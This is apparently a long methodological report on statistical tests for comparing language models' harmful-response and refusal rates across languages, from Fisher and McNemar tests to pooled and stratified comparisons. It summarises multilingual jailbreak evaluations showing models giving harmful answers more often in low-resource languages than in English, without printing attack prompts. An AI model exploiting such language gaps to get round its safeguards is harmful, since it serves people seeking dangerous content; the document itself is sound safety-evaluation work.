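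That figure comes from the least favourable common rate, 50%. Five harmful answers to 50 prompts make such a rate very implausible. At a common rate of 10%, the same tables have a total probability of only 1.8%. Fay and Hunsberger describe a refinement by Berger and Boos that searches only the common rates inside a very wide confidence interval and adds to the p-value the small chance that the interval misses the true rate. With a 99.9% interval, this lowers the Boschloo p-value to roughly 0.025 (own calculation).

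| Test of 0 of 25 against 5 of 25 | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Chi-squared with Yates' correction | 0.059 |
| Fisher's exact test | 0.0502 |
| Boschloo's test | 0.033 |
| Fisher's test, mid-p version | 0.025 |
| Barnard's test, ranked by standardised difference | 0.021 |
| "N − 1" chi-squared | 0.020 |

The counts are the same in every row, and all p-values were calculated for this report. An evaluator who tries several tests and then reports one can choose whether Hindi "differs significantly" from English. The test, the choice of a one-sided or two-sided version, and the significance level therefore belong in a plan written before anyone runs the model.

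Prescott suggests that the choice of test may already have influenced medical care. In an Australian trial, paramedics intubated some patients with severe head injuries at the scene, while others waited until they reached hospital. The main outcome showed no significant difference. One secondary outcome did, with p = 0.046 from an uncorrected chi-squared test, and the paper's summary presented that result as the conclusion. Doubling Fisher's one-sided p-value for the same outcome gives 0.06. The ambulance service later adopted the procedure for all comatose patients. Prescott only speculates that a different test would have changed the policy, but the trial shows how heavily readers can rely on a p-value just below 0.05.

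### The dispute over fixed totals

Statisticians have argued since the 1940s about whether the test should hold the total number of harmful answers fixed. Barnard's original example had two groups of three, with three successes in one and none in the other. If both groups have the same success rate, the probability of this table is 1/20 when the total number of successes is fixed along with the group sizes. When only the group sizes are fixed, the probability is at most 1/64, which it reaches at a success rate of one half.

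Yates showed that the two figures differ by a single factor, the 20/64 chance of getting three successes in total, since 20/64 × 1/20 = 1/64. The disagreement is about whether to include that factor in the p-value. Yates thought it should be left out, because the total gives almost no information about which group did better. It only affects how sensitive the comparison is, since a clear result is possible with three successes out of six but not with zero or six.

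He made the point with a card game. Two players deal five cards from each of two packs and bet on whether the first pack will yield at least three more red cards than the second. Over all deals, the chance is about 5.5%. But if one player learns the total number of red cards, the chance becomes 10.3% for a total of five, 2.4% for six, and zero for two. The player who uses this information will win money from the one who keeps betting as if the chance were 5.5%.

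The case against Fisher's test is based on how often a test is wrong over many uses. In 1978, Joseph Berkson calculated how often one-sided tests at the 5% level would wrongly reject the hypothesis that two groups had equal rates. With 20 subjects per group and a true rate of 20% in both, Fisher's test did so 2.3% of the time and the uncorrected chi-squared test 5.1%. Berkson concluded that researchers comparing groups of equal size should stop using Fisher's test. Yates replied that the comparison was irrelevant because fixed levels such as 5% make little sense when p-values can take only certain values. He thought researchers should simply report the p-value.

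Barnard himself had changed sides by 1949. In the discussion printed with Yates's paper, he estimated that in his old three-against-three example, the split between the groups carries almost 14 times as much information about the difference as the total does. Fay and Hunsberger note that most other discussants also agreed with Yates, while recent reviews give more weight to power.

Stating what the p-value is for resolves much of this disagreement. If it describes the evidence in one table, Yates is right that 0.0502 and 0.049 mean practically the same thing, and the evaluator doesn't need a different test. But if a developer will delay a release whenever p < 0.05, that rule's error rates over many evaluations matter. A rule that almost never raises a false alarm but misses most real gaps of 20 points is a poor safety check.

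For quality control, Yates also proposed labelling a sample "No verdict" and testing again when no split of the results could be significant. Safety evaluators could do the same. With 25 prompts in each of two languages, Fisher's test cannot give a significant result if there are five or fewer harmful answers in total. If both true rates were 5%, this would happen in about 96% of evaluations (own calculation). Reporting such a result as "no significant difference" may lead readers to think the test could have found one.

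### Which test to use

Lydersen, Fagerland and Laake (2009), in *Recommended tests for association in 2×2 tables*, advise against the traditional Fisher test in almost all cases. They recommend either an unconditional test, which does not fix the total, such as Boschloo's, or the mid-p version of Fisher's test, which gives similar results and is easier to compute. Unconditional tests used to take too long to calculate, but computing time is no longer a serious obstacle for small tables.

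Lydersen and colleagues give an example that closely resembles the comparison of Hindi and English. In a randomised trial of epinephrine in children with cardiac arrest, one of 34 children survived for 24 hours after a high dose, and seven of 34 after a standard dose. Fisher's two-sided p-value is 0.054 and the mid-p-value is 0.030 (own calculation). Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011) use the same trial to compare confidence intervals.

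Campbell (2007), in *Chi-Squared and Fisher-Irwin Tests of Two-by-Two Tables with Small Sample Recommendations*, arrived at a different rule. If the expected count in every cell of the table is at least 1, he recommends the "N − 1" chi-squared test. Otherwise he recommends Fisher's test with Irwin's rule. With *a* and *b* for the harmful and safe answers in the first group and *c* and *d* for those in the second, the statistic is

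(*N* − 1)(*ad* − *bc*)² / [(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)],

which the evaluator compares with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The expected count is what a cell would contain on average if the rates were equal. For the Hindi contextual requests, the smallest is 2.5, so Campbell's rule selects the chi-squared test. For one harmful answer to 50 standard requests in Yoruba and none in English, it is 0.5, and the rule selects Fisher's.

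The chi-squared test is quick, but it relies on a normal approximation and does not guarantee its error rate. Fisher's test is conservative on average, but it can still give the smaller p-value on a particular table. For 0 of 75 against 35 of 375, Fisher's test gives 0.0018 and the chi-squared test gives 0.006 (own calculation). This happens because the hypergeometric distribution is lopsided here, so a count of zero in English is less likely than a normal curve with the same spread would suggest.

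For a new evaluation that compares two independent groups, Boschloo's test is a better default than Fisher's. It limits false positives as Fisher's does and always has at least as much power. Like other unconditional tests, though, it can give p-values that change strangely when observations are added. Fay and Hunsberger cite an unconditional test that gives p = 0.0496 for 5 of 9 successes against 7 of 7. Adding one observation to the second group raises the p-value above 0.05, whether that observation is a success or a failure. An evaluator should therefore also fix the number of prompts in advance, rather than add a few and test again.

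Fisher's test is still acceptable for a result as clear as the pooled one. Because it is conservative, it can miss a real difference, but that does not make a small p-value less credible.

### The size of the difference

A p-value does not show how large the difference between two rates is. Yates pointed out that a trial gives p = 1 whether nobody in either group falls ill or everybody does. Similarly, a model that gives 0 harmful answers out of 25 in each of two languages and a model that gives 25 out of 25 in each both show no significant difference between languages, although the second model is unsafe in both. An evaluator should report both rates, their difference and an interval for the difference beside every p-value.

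The textbook interval for a difference between two rates uses a standard error found by adding their estimated variances and taking the square root. Bowyer and colleagues find that this interval is also unreliable in small samples. In the pooled comparison, the observed English rate is zero, so its estimated variance is zero too, and the resulting interval of 6.4 to 12.3 percentage points leaves out any uncertainty about that rate.

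Robert Newcombe's method, published in 1998, combines the Wilson limits of the two rates instead. Let *d* = *p̂*₂ − *p̂*₁ be the observed difference, with English as group 1, and let *l* and *u* be the lower and upper Wilson limits for each group. The limits for the difference are

lower = *d* − √[(*p̂*₂ − *l*₂)² + (*u*₁ − *p̂*₁)²],

upper = *d* + √[(*u*₂ − *p̂*₂)² + (*p̂*₁ − *l*₁)²].

The true difference is smaller than the observed one if the true rate is lower than observed in the other languages and higher than observed in English. The lower limit therefore uses the lower Wilson limit for the other languages and the upper Wilson limit for English. Squaring the distances between the observed rates and these limits before adding them accounts for both estimates being unlikely to be far off at once.

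The Wilson interval is 0% to 4.9% for English and 6.8% to 12.7% for the other five languages. In percentage points, the lower limit for the difference is 9.3 − √(2.5² + 4.9²) = 3.8. The English rate cannot be below zero, so it adds nothing to the upper limit, which is 9.3 + 3.4 = 12.7 (own calculation). The true gap could plausibly be less than half the pooled estimate of 9.3 points. Most of the uncertainty at the lower end comes from having only 75 English prompts, so adding prompts in the other languages would do little to reduce it.

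An interval and a test can lead to different conclusions near the significance threshold. For the contextual requests in Hindi and English, Newcombe's interval runs from 2.6 to 39.1 points and excludes zero, although Fisher's p-value is above 0.05. Newcombe also proposed a version with a continuity correction, which Prescott recommends when an exact interval would take too long to compute. This version runs from −0.7 to 41.3 points and includes zero, consistent with Fisher's test (own calculation). The evaluator should choose the interval and test together, pairing the ordinary interval with a mid-p or Boschloo test and the corrected interval with Fisher's. Even these pairings can occasionally disagree, and the width of either interval is more informative than whether it includes zero.

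Many papers report an odds ratio instead of a difference. The odds of a harmful answer are the number of harmful answers divided by the number of safe ones. In the pooled comparison, the odds are 35/340 in the other languages and 0/75 in English, so the odds ratio requires dividing by zero. A larger odds ratio always fits these counts better than a smaller one, so no finite value fits best. The ratio of the two rates has the same problem.

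A common fix for the zero count is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts, which gives an odds ratio of 15.7. Adding 0.1 gives 77.5. The result depends almost entirely on the constant, so neither number is a useful estimate. The data still provide a lower limit, because a model with nearly equal rates would rarely produce zero harmful answers in English. The exact 95% interval, based on the same hypergeometric reasoning as Fisher's test, runs from 1.9 to infinity (own calculation). If a reader needs an odds ratio, the evaluator can report that interval without a point estimate.

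## What does a pooled comparison show, and what does it leave open?

The clearest result in Gaikwad's data comes from pooling five languages, which gave 35 harmful answers to 375 prompts, compared with none to 75 prompts in English. The p-value is small under every test in the previous section. But very different sets of per-language counts can add up to the same total of 35.

### The pooled hypothesis

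Let *p*ᴇ be the true harmful-response rate in English, let *p*₁ to *p*₅ be the true rates in the other five languages, and let *n*₁ to *n*₅ be the numbers of prompts in those languages. The pooled rate is

*p̄* = (*n*₁*p*₁ + … + *n*₅*p*₅) / (*n*₁ + … + *n*₅),

and the null hypothesis is *p*ᴇ = *p̄*. An evaluator who rejects it because the English count is too low can conclude that the average rate in the tested languages, weighted by their prompts, is higher than the rate in English.

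The weights come from the design of the evaluation. Gaikwad sent 75 prompts in each language, so Hindi and Yoruba count equally, regardless of how many people speak them. Two-thirds of the prompts are standard requests because HarmBench has twice as many standard requests as contextual ones. If both types counted equally, the observed gap would be 11.8 percentage points instead of 9.3 (own calculation).

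The p-value calculation assumes both that *p*ᴇ = *p̄* and that all 450 prompts have the same chance of a harmful answer. If the rates differ among the five languages, the total number of harmful answers varies less from sample to sample than the calculation assumes. Suppose the model gave harmful answers to 46.7% of requests in Yoruba and to none in the other four languages. The pooled rate would still be 9.3%, but the variance of the total would be 18.7 instead of 31.7 (own calculation). Differences among the pooled languages therefore make the test somewhat conservative and do not undermine a rejection.

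If all 35 harmful answers had been in Yoruba, the table for Fisher's test would be the same, and so would the p-value of 0.0013. Rejecting the pooled hypothesis therefore does not show that each of the five languages has a higher rate than English, or that the five languages are alike. The result also does not apply to untested languages.

Gaikwad's looser claim, that the model gave some harmful answers in every language except English, doesn't require a statistical test for the other five languages. One correctly labelled harmful answer is enough to show that a language's rate is above zero, and the judge found at least five in each of those languages. But to claim that the rate is higher in Tagalog than in English, an evaluator would need a separate test for Tagalog and a correction for testing several languages.

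### What pooling gains

Evaluators accept these limits because pooling makes a real gap much easier to detect. In the earlier example, a model never gives a harmful answer in English but gives one for 5% of requests in other languages, with 75 prompts per language. If the evaluator doubles Fisher's one-sided p-value, pooling five of those languages instead of testing one raises the chance of reaching p < 0.05 from about 17% to about 42%. At a true rate of 10%, the chance rises from 77% to more than 99% (own calculation).

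The size of the English sample limits this gain. If the evaluator knew that the rate in the other languages was exactly 9.3%, the chance of 75 safe answers in English at that rate would be 0.0006, only about half of Gaikwad's p-value (own calculation). So thousands of extra prompts in Hindi or Swahili could not have strengthened the evidence beyond that.

### When the total misleads

A single extreme language can account for the whole result, as in the Yoruba example. The evaluator can check for this by repeating the test with each language left out in turn. In Gaikwad's data, the one-sided p-value then stays between 0.0009 and 0.0019 (own calculation), so the result does not depend on any one language.

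Differences in opposite directions can cancel out in a pooled comparison. Suppose a model answered 75 prompts in each of six languages and gave 7 harmful answers in English, 14 in each of two other languages, 7 in a fourth, and none in the last two. The rate would be 9.3% both in English and in the other five languages combined, so the pooled comparison would find no gap, even though the model gave harmful answers twice as often in two languages as in English. Some models do worst in English, so an evaluator cannot assume that all the differences are in the same direction.

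The third danger is Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) defines it as an association that appears, disappears or reverses when an analyst divides a population into subpopulations. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, a larger share of people with known infections died in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China.

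The same thing can happen in a multilingual evaluation if the mix of prompts differs between languages. In this invented example, an evaluator has discarded most of the standard requests in the other languages because the translations failed a quality check:

| Invented data | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Standard requests | 3 of 50 (6%) | 3 of 75 (4%) |
| Contextual requests | 6 of 25 (24%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
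| All requests | 9 of 75 (12%) | 63 of 375 (16.8%) |

The model gives harmful answers more often in English than in the other languages on both kinds of request, but less often in English overall. Contextual requests lead to harmful answers more often in every language, and they make up 80% of the prompts in the other languages but a third in English. The overall rates therefore mostly reflect the mix of requests the evaluator sent in each language.

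An evaluator can rule out such a reversal in advance by keeping the ratio between the sizes of the two groups the same in every subset, according to a theorem cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Gaikwad's design keeps this ratio at 1 to 5, with 50 English prompts and 250 in other languages in the standard subset, and 25 and 125 in the contextual subset. Dropping the copyright requests from all six languages did not change the ratio.

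With equal ratios, the pooled difference must also lie between the differences in the subsets. Here the subset differences are 4.4 points for standard requests and 19.2 for contextual ones, and the pooled difference is 9.3. A pooled odds ratio can fall outside the range of the subset odds ratios. Suppose the rates were 10% in English and 50% elsewhere on one subset, and 50% and 90% on another of equal size. The odds ratio would be 9 in each subset but only 5.4 in the pooled data (own calculation), even though the mix of prompts is identical. This is another reason to report a difference between rates.

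### Testing within each subset

If the mix of prompts is unequal, the evaluator can compare the languages within each subset of prompts and then combine the results. Statisticians call these subsets strata, and the usual stratified test for two-by-two tables is the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test. *Clarifying the Role of the Mantel-Haenszel Risk Difference Estimator* (Qiu, Qian and colleagues, 2024) explains that the test uses the same hypergeometric reasoning as Fisher's test, but holds the row and column totals fixed within each stratum.

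Suppose stratum *k* has *Nₖ* prompts, of which *nₖ* are in English, and *mₖ* harmful answers, of which *xₖ* are in English. If the true rates are equal within the stratum, the expected number of harmful answers in English and its variance are

*Eₖ* = *nₖmₖ*/*Nₖ*,

*Vₖ* = *nₖ*(*Nₖ* − *nₖ*)*mₖ*(*Nₖ* − *mₖ*) / [*Nₖ*²(*Nₖ* − 1)].

The test adds up the differences between observed and expected counts, squares the sum, and divides by the total variance:

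[Σ(*xₖ* − *Eₖ*)]² / Σ*Vₖ*.

The evaluator compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Because the test adds the differences before squaring them, an English count that is lower than expected in one subset offsets one that is higher than expected in another. *Searching for significant patterns in stratified data*, a 2015 paper on data mining, contrasts this with methods that calculate a separate p-value for each table and combine the p-values without regard to direction.

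For Gaikwad's data, the calculation is:

| Subset | English | Other five | Expected in English | Variance | Exact one-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 of 50 | 11 of 250 | 1.83 | 1.48 | 0.130 |
| Contextual | 0 of 25 | 24 of 125 | 4.00 | 2.82 | 0.0083 |
| Both, stratified | 0 of 75 | 35 of 375 | 5.83 | 4.30 | 0.0011 |

The statistic is 5.83²/4.30 = 7.92, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.005, or 0.0024 one-sided (own calculation).

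The exact version does not use the chi-squared approximation. The evaluator calculates the hypergeometric probability of each possible count of harmful English answers in each subset, then combines these to get the probability of each possible total. For example, a total of one can come from one harmful answer in the standard subset and none in the contextual subset, or the reverse, so the evaluator adds the probabilities of those two outcomes. A total of zero requires zero in both subsets, so its probability is 0.130 × 0.0083 = 0.0011, which is the exact one-sided p-value. The product of two p-values is not, in general, a p-value. Multiplying them works here only because English had no harmful answers in either subset.

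Stratifying changes the p-value little (the unstratified value was 0.0013), but it shows that most of the evidence comes from contextual requests. The gap is 19.2 points on contextual requests, with a Newcombe interval from 4.6 to 27.0, and 4.4 points on standard requests, with an interval from −3.0 to 7.7 (own calculation). With 11 harmful answers in total, the standard subset could not have produced a significant result on its own, because the smallest one-sided p-value the test could have given was 0.13. The observed p-value of 0.13 therefore does not show that the model treats standard requests alike in all languages.

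Glimm (2026), in *The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test as a test of the average treatment effect*, shows that the test does not need to assume that all strata share one odds ratio, though textbooks often introduce it as a test of that shared ratio. If the ratio of the two groups' sizes is the same in every stratum, as in Gaikwad's design, the sum in the numerator is the pooled difference between the two rates multiplied by a constant, so stratifying affects only the variance.

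Glimm distinguishes two null hypotheses. The strong one is that the two groups have equal rates in every stratum. The weak one is that the average difference across strata is zero, so a higher rate in one stratum may offset a lower rate in another. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) notes that the strong hypothesis implies the weak one when the analyst measures differences between rates, but not the reverse. A one-sided rejection of the strong hypothesis shows that the rate is higher in at least one stratum, provided it is not lower in any other.

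The test is reliable for the strong hypothesis even with small strata. Glimm simulated clinical trials of 100 or 200 patients in four or eight strata. The one-sided test at the 2.5% level gave false positives in 2.3 to 2.6% of them. A test that estimated the variance separately from each group's observed rates gave false positives in up to 4%, because observed rates near zero make the estimated variance too small.

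For the weak hypothesis, the test has the correct error rate in large samples only if the two groups are equal in size. Glimm calculates an extreme example in which effects of plus and minus 25 points cancel. A test at the 5% level then rejects 8.7% of the time when one group has nine times as many patients as the other, and 2.5% of the time when the sizes are reversed. Gaikwad's groups differ in size by a factor of five, so this could matter if the other languages did better than English on one kind of request and worse on the other. The counts show no such pattern, since English has no harmful answers in either subset.

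### Differences among the pooled languages

A heterogeneity test checks whether the true rates differ among the five pooled languages. The null hypothesis is *p*₁ = *p*₂ = … = *p*₅. The usual test squares the difference between each observed count and its expected count, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results for harmful and safe answers.

The counts of harmful answers are 7, 8, 8, 7 and 5, with an average of 7 harmful and 68 safe answers per language. The squared differences from 7 are 0, 1, 1, 0 and 4, which sum to 6, so the chi-squared statistic is 6/7 + 6/68 = 0.95. Five languages give four degrees of freedom, so the p-value is 0.92 (own calculation).

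Such a large p-value does not show that the languages are equally safe, because the test would often miss sizeable differences. If the true rates were 5%, 7%, 9%, 11% and 13%, harmful answers would be more than twice as common in the riskiest language as in the safest. With 75 separately drawn prompts per language, a test at the 5% level would detect a difference among the languages in only about 30% of evaluations (own calculation). Comparing a single pair of languages is no more informative. Swahili's observed rate is 4 points above Tagalog's, but the Newcombe interval for the difference runs from −5.5 to 13.8 points (own calculation).

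The five counts are closer together than chance would usually make them. If the true rates were equal and the prompts independent, about 92% of evaluations would give a larger test statistic. This is some evidence against a wide spread of true rates, but all five languages used the same 75 requests, and a request that gets a harmful answer in Hindi may well get one in Bengali too. Using the same requests makes the counts more similar even if the true rates differ.

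To show that languages are similar, an evaluator should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then collect enough prompts to rule out a difference that large. That would take many more than 75 prompts per language.

This matters for Gaikwad's broader thesis that English-centred benchmarks miss harms in a systematic pattern. Gaikwad says a random distribution of those harms across languages would count against the thesis, and offers the experiment as a first test. The pooled comparison supports a difference between English and the other five languages. The counts show no further pattern among those five, though the sample is too small to rule one out.

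### One test across all the languages

Some evaluators include English in the heterogeneity test, which makes it an omnibus test of whether any of the languages differ. For Gaikwad's six languages, the statistic is 8.71 with five degrees of freedom, and p = 0.12 (own calculation). An evaluator who ran only this test would report no significant effect of language, although the pooled comparison gives p = 0.0013 on the same counts.

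The statistic splits into 7.59 for the gap between English and the other languages and 1.12 for differences among the other languages (own calculation). The 5% critical value is 3.84 with one degree of freedom and 11.07 with five. The omnibus test covers every possible pattern of differences, so it is less sensitive to any particular one.

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, used omnibus tests to compare English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu across seven commercial models. For single requests, the test of harmful against other answers gave a statistic of 8.07 with four degrees of freedom (p = 0.089), and they concluded that language does not determine whether an answer is harmful. The p-value does not support that conclusion, especially as English had the lowest rate of harmful answers in every model. Comparing English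 with the other four languages pooled would have given p < 0.05 on the same counts if about half of the 8.07 came from that difference.

For multi-turn conversations, the omnibus statistic was 92.58, with p < 0.001. The average harmful-response rate was highest in English, at 72.7%, and lowest in isiXhosa, at 45.7%. The omnibus test doesn't show which languages had higher rates, so a reader who expected English to be the safest might take the test result alone as confirmation. Evaluators therefore need to publish the rates alongside it. Marx and Dunaiski attribute the low rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu to poor translation rather than to stronger safeguards.

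Both tests also treat seven models' answers to the same prompts as independent, so the p-values are only approximate.

An omnibus test suits an evaluator who has no prior expectation about which languages will differ. If the question is whether English is safer than the rest, the pooled comparison tests this more directly and with more power. The evaluator has to choose between the two tests before seeing the counts, because if English happens to have the lowest rate, it will often look unusual in hindsight.

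### Languages that nobody tested

The pooled comparison treats the prompt as the sampling unit, so its p-value describes what might happen with other prompts in the same six languages. To draw conclusions about languages in general, the evaluator has to treat each language as one observation, which gives Gaikwad's study a sample of five, plus English.

Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, illustrate the problem using an invented trial of two cat-food recipes. An expert records 56 meals from only seven cats, and one recipe seems more popular. But each cat has its own tastes, so recording more meals from the same seven would give more information about those cats and little about others. The 375 answers in five languages have the same structure.

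How much this matters depends on how much the true rates vary between languages. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, measured how much four models' scores on a multilingual question-answering benchmark varied. The standard deviation between languages was 5 to 12 points, while resampling the questions and the models' answers within a language gave an average standard deviation of only 0.7 to 1.5 points. Harmful-response rates may vary less than question-answering scores. Gaikwad's five counts show no variation beyond noise, but five languages are too few to estimate the spread well.

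If the true harmful-response rates across a larger population of languages had a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the average over five randomly chosen languages would be 2.0 points instead of the 1.5 calculated from the 375 prompts alone. Reducing it below 1.3 points would require more languages, not just more prompts in the same five (own calculation).

A permutation test that compares English with five other languages cannot give a p-value below about 0.17, however many prompts the evaluator sends. *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (Hagemann, 2017) describes such a test for economists who compare a few large groups, such as states with and without a new law. The analyst gives the "treated" label to every possible choice of groups and recalculates the difference each time. The p-value is the share of labellings that give a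 difference at least as large as the real one. With one English group and five others, there are only six labellings. If the six languages are exchangeable, meaning that each was equally likely to have the lowest rate, English would have the lowest rate one time in six by chance.

*Short-Run Multi-Outcome Effects of Nightlife Regulation in San Juan*, a 2025 study that compares one treated unit with a pool of untreated ones, states that the smallest possible p-value with *N* comparison units is 1/(*N* + 1). To reach 0.05, an evaluator would need 19 other languages, and English would need to have the lowest rate of all 20.

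Comparing several languages with several others is more efficient. With three languages on each side, there are 20 possible labellings, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05. Hagemann reports that the method performs well with as few as three treated and three untreated groups. An evaluator could compare three languages that a developer supports with three that it does not.

English dominates safety training, so one can object that it was never exchangeable with Yoruba and that there was good reason to expect a lower rate in English before anyone ran the model. This is a fair reason to believe that the pattern extends to other languages, but it comes from knowledge about training, and Gaikwad's six counts add little to it. Even if the five other languages were a random draw from all languages, and each true rate were known to exceed the English one, the one-sided 95% lower limit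 on the share of languages with a higher rate than English would be only 55% (own calculation).

Evaluators usually choose languages for which they have translators, data or a working translation model, rather than drawing them at random. *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (2024) compares ways of choosing test languages and finds that convenience samples consistently overestimate average performance across all the languages in a data set. Samples chosen for variety in grammar and structure gave closer estimates. The study measured accuracy, not safety, so it does not show whether a convenience sample would overestimate or underestimate a harmful-response rate.

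### When the pooled comparison is the strongest defensible claim

An evaluator can reasonably lead with the pooled test, as Gaikwad does, when the per-language counts are too small for separate conclusions and the question is how English compares with a group of other languages. The evaluator should choose that group and the prompts to include before seeing any answers. Gaikwad excluded the copyright requests late, which falls short of this standard.

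The languages also need the same mix of prompts, or else the evaluator should use a stratified test. The result should hold when any one language is left out, and the per-language rates should not fall on both sides of the English rate. Gaikwad's data meet these three conditions. The pooled comparison does not require a non-significant heterogeneity test, because an average can be informative even when the per-language rates differ, as long as the evaluator publishes those rates.

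The wording of a conclusion has to match the hypothesis tested. Gaikwad's counts support the claim that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave answers labelled harmful more often on average across five tested languages than in English. The claim that the model is less safe in every language except English would need evidence about each language, including thousands that Gaikwad did not test.

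## What changes when every language gets the same prompts?

The pooled comparison in Gaikwad's data uses 450 answers, 375 of them in languages other than English, but only 75 different requests. Fisher's test treats the 450 answers as independent, although five harmful answers to the same request provide less information about the model than one harmful answer to each of five requests.

Sharing the prompts also has an advantage, because an evaluator can compare two languages request by request. Fisher's test makes no use of this.

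### McNemar's test

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10 of 75 requests in English and to 18 of the same 75 in Hindi. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.14. These counts could come from very different amounts of overlap between the languages. The ten requests that get harmful answers in English may all get them in Hindi too, in which case Hindi does worse on eight requests and English on none. Or no request may get a harmful answer in both languages, and then Hindi does worse on 18 and English on ten.

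McNemar's test distinguishes these cases by using only the discordant pairs, which are the prompts that get a harmful answer in one language and a safe answer in the other. A prompt with the same result in both languages does not indicate which language is worse. If the language makes no difference, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Let *b* be the number of prompts with a harmful answer only in Hindi, *c* the number with a harmful answer only in English, and *n* = *b* + *c*. The exact one-sided p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven in *n* tosses:

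p = [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, min(*b*, *c*))] / 2ⁿ.

The two-sided p-value, which is twice the one-sided value, is 0.008 when the discordant pairs split eight to none and 0.18 when they split 18 to ten (own calculation). The two rates alone do not determine the result, so an evaluator who uses shared prompts should also publish the discordant counts.

Gaikwad's table is an exception because English had no harmful answers. Every harmful answer in another language therefore belongs to a discordant pair, and the formula reduces to 2/2ⁿ.

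| Compared with English | Discordant pairs | McNemar, exact | McNemar, mid-p | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagalog | 5 to 0 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.058 |
| Hindi, Yoruba | 7 to 0 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Swahili, Bengali | 8 to 0 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.006 |

All the p-values are two-sided (own calculation), and none is corrected for testing five languages. The exact test cannot reach p < 0.05 with fewer than six discordant pairs, so the five harmful answers in Tagalog could not have produced a significant result.

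Pairing does not lower the p-values here. It helps when the same prompts draw harmful answers in both languages, because the comparison then removes the variation between easy and hard prompts. The English prompts drew no harmful answers, so there is no shared variation to remove.

The mid-p column uses the same adjustment as the mid-p version of Fisher's test. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated the false-positive rates of five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a stated level of 5%, the exact test gave false positives 2.0% of the time on average, and 0.9% with 30 pairs or fewer. The mid-p version averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%, although it isn't guaranteed to stay within that limit. The ordinary chi-squared version exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never by more than 0.4 percentage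 points. Fagerland and colleagues advise against reporting the exact test at all and recommend the mid-p version as an easy alternative.

One of their examples is close in size to a safety evaluation. Doctors tested 21 children for overreactive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children developed the condition and one lost it. The exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p-value is 0.039.

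### Refusals in English and Somali

*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) applied the exact test to a benchmark designed for paired comparisons. The benchmark contains 100 harmful requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench, another common list. Each request appears in English and in a Somali version checked by Dahir, a native speaker. Four small open-weight models answered every request once in each language. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the answers as refused, complied or unclear, and Dahir labelled the 34 that it declined to judge.

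| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Refused only in English / only in Somali | Exact two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 93 / 0 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 82 / 4 | 6 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 73 / 2 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 40 / 0 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |

The gap between the two rates is the difference between the discordant counts divided by the number of prompts. For Aya, the gap is (82 − 4)/100, or 78 percentage points.

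Dahir computed intervals for the gaps with a paired bootstrap, which draws 100 prompts with replacement and keeps both answers to each prompt together. The interval for Llama runs from 88 to 98 points. It is somewhat too narrow because every resample has an English refusal rate of 100%. Newcombe's method gives a lower limit of about 85 points (own calculation), but the correction isn't important with a gap this large.

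One hundred pairs are more than enough to detect gaps of 40 to 93 points, but often too few to detect the smaller gaps that Gaikwad found. If a model never gives a harmful answer in English but gives one to 5% of requests in another language, the exact test would reach p < 0.05 in about 38% of evaluations with 100 prompts (own calculation).

For three of the four models, most of the Somali answers that were not refusals were unclear, so a gap in refusal rates is also not a gap in harmful-response rates. Llama, the model that Gaikwad tested, complied with 12 requests in Somali and none in English. These 12 discordant pairs give a p-value of 0.0005 (own calculation). Llama's 12% compliance rate in Somali is close to Gaikwad's pooled 9.3%, though the requests and the judge were different.

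### Several languages at once

Extending McNemar's test to the pooled comparison by matching all 375 non-English answers with their English counterparts would count each English answer five times, as if Gaikwad had sent 375 separate requests in English. The result would be 35 discordant pairs in one direction and none in the other, and the p-value of about 6 in 100 billion would be wrong.

A permutation test avoids this mistake by keeping the six answers to each prompt together. If the language makes no difference, their language labels are interchangeable. The evaluator shuffles the labels separately for each prompt, counts the harmful answers labeled English, and repeats this thousands of times. The one-sided p-value is the share of shuffles in which that count is less than or equal to the count in the original data.

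For Gaikwad's data, the evaluator can calculate the p-value without shuffling. If a request got harmful answers in *k* of the six languages, the probability that a random assignment of language labels gives none of them the English label is (6 − *k*)/6, or 5/6 when there is only one. The p-value is the product of these probabilities over all the requests that got a harmful answer.

The published table does not show how many different requests received the 35 harmful answers. If each was to a different request, the one-sided p-value is (5/6)³⁵, or 0.0017. Any overlap makes it smaller, because two harmful answers to one request contribute a factor of 4/6 (0.667), while two to different requests contribute 25/36 (0.694). The one-sided p-value is therefore at most 0.0017, compared with 0.0013 from Fisher's test, and doubling it gives at most 0.0034 (own calculation). The pooled result for these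 75 requests does not depend on Fisher's assumption that the answers are independent.

The permutation test in the previous section relabelled whole languages, whereas shuffling language labels within each prompt only tests whether the language made any difference to the answers in this evaluation. That difference could also come from the judge rather than the model. If the judge flags safe answers more often in Yoruba, the labels are not interchangeable even if the model behaves identically in every language.

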